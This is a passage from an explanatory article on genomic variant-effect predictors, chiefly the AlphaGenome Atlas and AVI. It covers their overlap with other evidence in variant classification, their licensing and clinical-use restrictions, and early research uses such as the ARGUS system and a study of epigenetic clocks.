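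| CADD | High, because it uses conservation and many similar annotations |
| SpliceAI or Pangolin | High for splicing variants, because all three recognize splice sites from the sequence |
| Absence from gnomAD | Partial, because AVI learned from frequencies but does not use the variant's own |
| Inheritance or the patient's symptoms | Little or none |
| An RNA experiment on the patient's cells | Little or none |

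AVI was trained with population frequency as its label but does not take it as an input, so two variants with the same inputs get the same score even if one is absent from gnomAD and the other is common. Checking gnomAD therefore still adds information about the particular variant. This is not true of predictors that take the variant's own frequency as an input. BayesDel is one such predictor, and ClinGen calibrated a version of it without frequency.

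Conservation can also enter a classification indirectly through the criterion PM1, which gives points to a variant in an important part of a protein, where harmful variants cluster and harmless ones are scarce. Such regions are often well conserved, and missense predictors tend to give variants in them high scores. ClinGen therefore limits the combined points from PM1 and PP3, the criterion for computational predictions, to four.

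This overlap matters less when a geneticist is only deciding what to investigate. A high AVI or SpliceAI score is a good reason to examine the RNA, and checking both can reveal a mistake in one of them. The overlap becomes a problem if the geneticist skips that experiment because the two scores agree.

### Who may use each catalog

The Atlas is free for non-commercial research through a website and a programming interface. It is also available as an add-on for Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents. On 8 September 2026, the AlphaGenome Atlas team said commercial access through Google Cloud would come "soon". DeepMind did not announce the terms, and even its sister company Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer, will need a commercial license, according to Kahn. Scientific American contrasts this with AlphaFold's database of protein structures, which was free to use.

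| Catalog | Academic research | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome Atlas | Free | License through Google Cloud, announced in September 2026 |
| AlphaMissense | Free | Free, with credit to the source |
| CADD | Free | Requires a license |
| SpliceAI | Free | Requires a license from Illumina |

DeepMind originally restricted AlphaMissense's scores to non-commercial use and later moved them to a more open license. Because its scores come with different licenses, dbNSFP offers a separate version for companies that omits the scores they may not use freely. The downloadable AVI scores reportedly have a more permissive license than the Atlas website, so a company should check the file's own terms.

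The terms for the AlphaGenome model are much stricter. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) predates the Atlas but covers any predictions made with the downloaded model. Only universities, nonprofit research institutes, government bodies and similar organizations may use these predictions, with an exception for journalism. A university may not run the model on behalf of a drug company.

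Researchers may publish their predictions if they attach Google's terms, but they generally may not use the predictions to train other machine-learning models. This could be a problem for a team that wants to combine AlphaGenome with other evidence in a new score, as DeepMind did with AVI. Google can also end a user's access and require the user to delete all copies. A diagnostic laboratory that must be able to reproduce an old analysis would find this hard to accept.

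The same terms forbid clinical use. According to the Atlas announcement, AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use". A university hospital may therefore be able to use the model to study unsolved cases but not to decide a patient's treatment. If the research suggests a cause, the hospital's diagnostic laboratory has to confirm it by other means.

These restrictions could also affect the plan to include AVI in Ensembl VEP. Both companies and universities use VEP, and many hospitals use it in routine diagnosis. A score that only some of them are allowed to use would be less valuable than AlphaMissense, however accurate it is.

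### Early research with the Atlas

The Atlas's most immediate benefit for researchers is convenience. "We literally can just look up everything," Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American. Sebat expects the Atlas to simplify the laboratory's work because its members will not have to compute predictions themselves. This could save a lot of time in a study of thousands of genomes, although the predictions are the same ones the model would produce.

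Other researchers use parts of the Atlas for work other than ranking variants. Julia Zeitlinger's team, for example, used the motif collection to identify proteins that leave the DNA open but still prevent a gene from switching on. Zeitlinger told Kahn that mapping thousands of their binding sites "would not have been possible" without the Atlas. Four decades of experiments have confirmed only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. The collection could suggest many new hypotheses, but researchers do not yet know how many of its motifs are real.

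ARGUS, a system for investigating single variants, uses the Atlas more cautiously. It begins with its own predictions of whether a variant changes the binding of a regulatory protein. It then checks a database of binding experiments and, if those are inconclusive, known motifs and a map of regulatory elements. Fixed rules determine what each result means. A language model writes the report and can choose which source to consult next, but cannot change the verdict.

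Dutta and colleagues adopted these rules after an error in an early version, when its language model's output stated that a cancer-related variant increased binding of the protein SP1. The claim was based on a large ratio between two predicted binding probabilities. But those probabilities were only 0.7% and 0.09%, so SP1 probably does not bind there whichever DNA letter is present. Users of the Atlas can avoid the same mistake by checking its active-allele scores.

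For that variant, the Atlas returned 1,617 predictions for protein binding. The team compared some of them with its own results but did not use them in ARGUS's verdicts. ARGUS returned a firm verdict only for FOXA1 and abstained on the other three proteins. AVI could not have helped choose between the proteins, because it gives one score for the whole variant. The team plans to add the Atlas's predictions for individual proteins as another source.

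AlphaGenome is also useful in aging research. Lim (2026), in *GIA*, studied epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical tags called methyl groups at selected DNA sites. Inherited variants can also affect these tags, so two people of the same age might get different estimates partly because of their genes. Lim found that 62.7% of the sites in 13 published clocks are known to be associated with an inherited variant, compared with 39.6% of similar sites outside the clocks.

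Lim then used AlphaGenome to score the main variants associated with the 15 most widely shared of these sites. As a group, they did not differ clearly from 15 comparison variants. The quantile scores did little to help rank them, because all 15 had at least one score of 0.95 or more for gene expression in blood. The raw scores differed more. One variant in the gene FHL2 stood out because AlphaGenome predicted a threefold increase in DNA accessibility in one type of blood cell precursor and about 35% more FHL2 RNA.

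The same FHL2 variant is associated with more methylation at two nearby clock sites, where methylation also rises with age. This makes it a good candidate for further study, but AlphaGenome does not predict methylation, and another variant inherited with this one could be responsible for the difference. Lim cites the Atlas but describes scoring the variants with AlphaGenome itself, which is practical for a study of 30 variants. The next step would be to test whether the clocks estimate older ages for carriers of the FHL2 variant.
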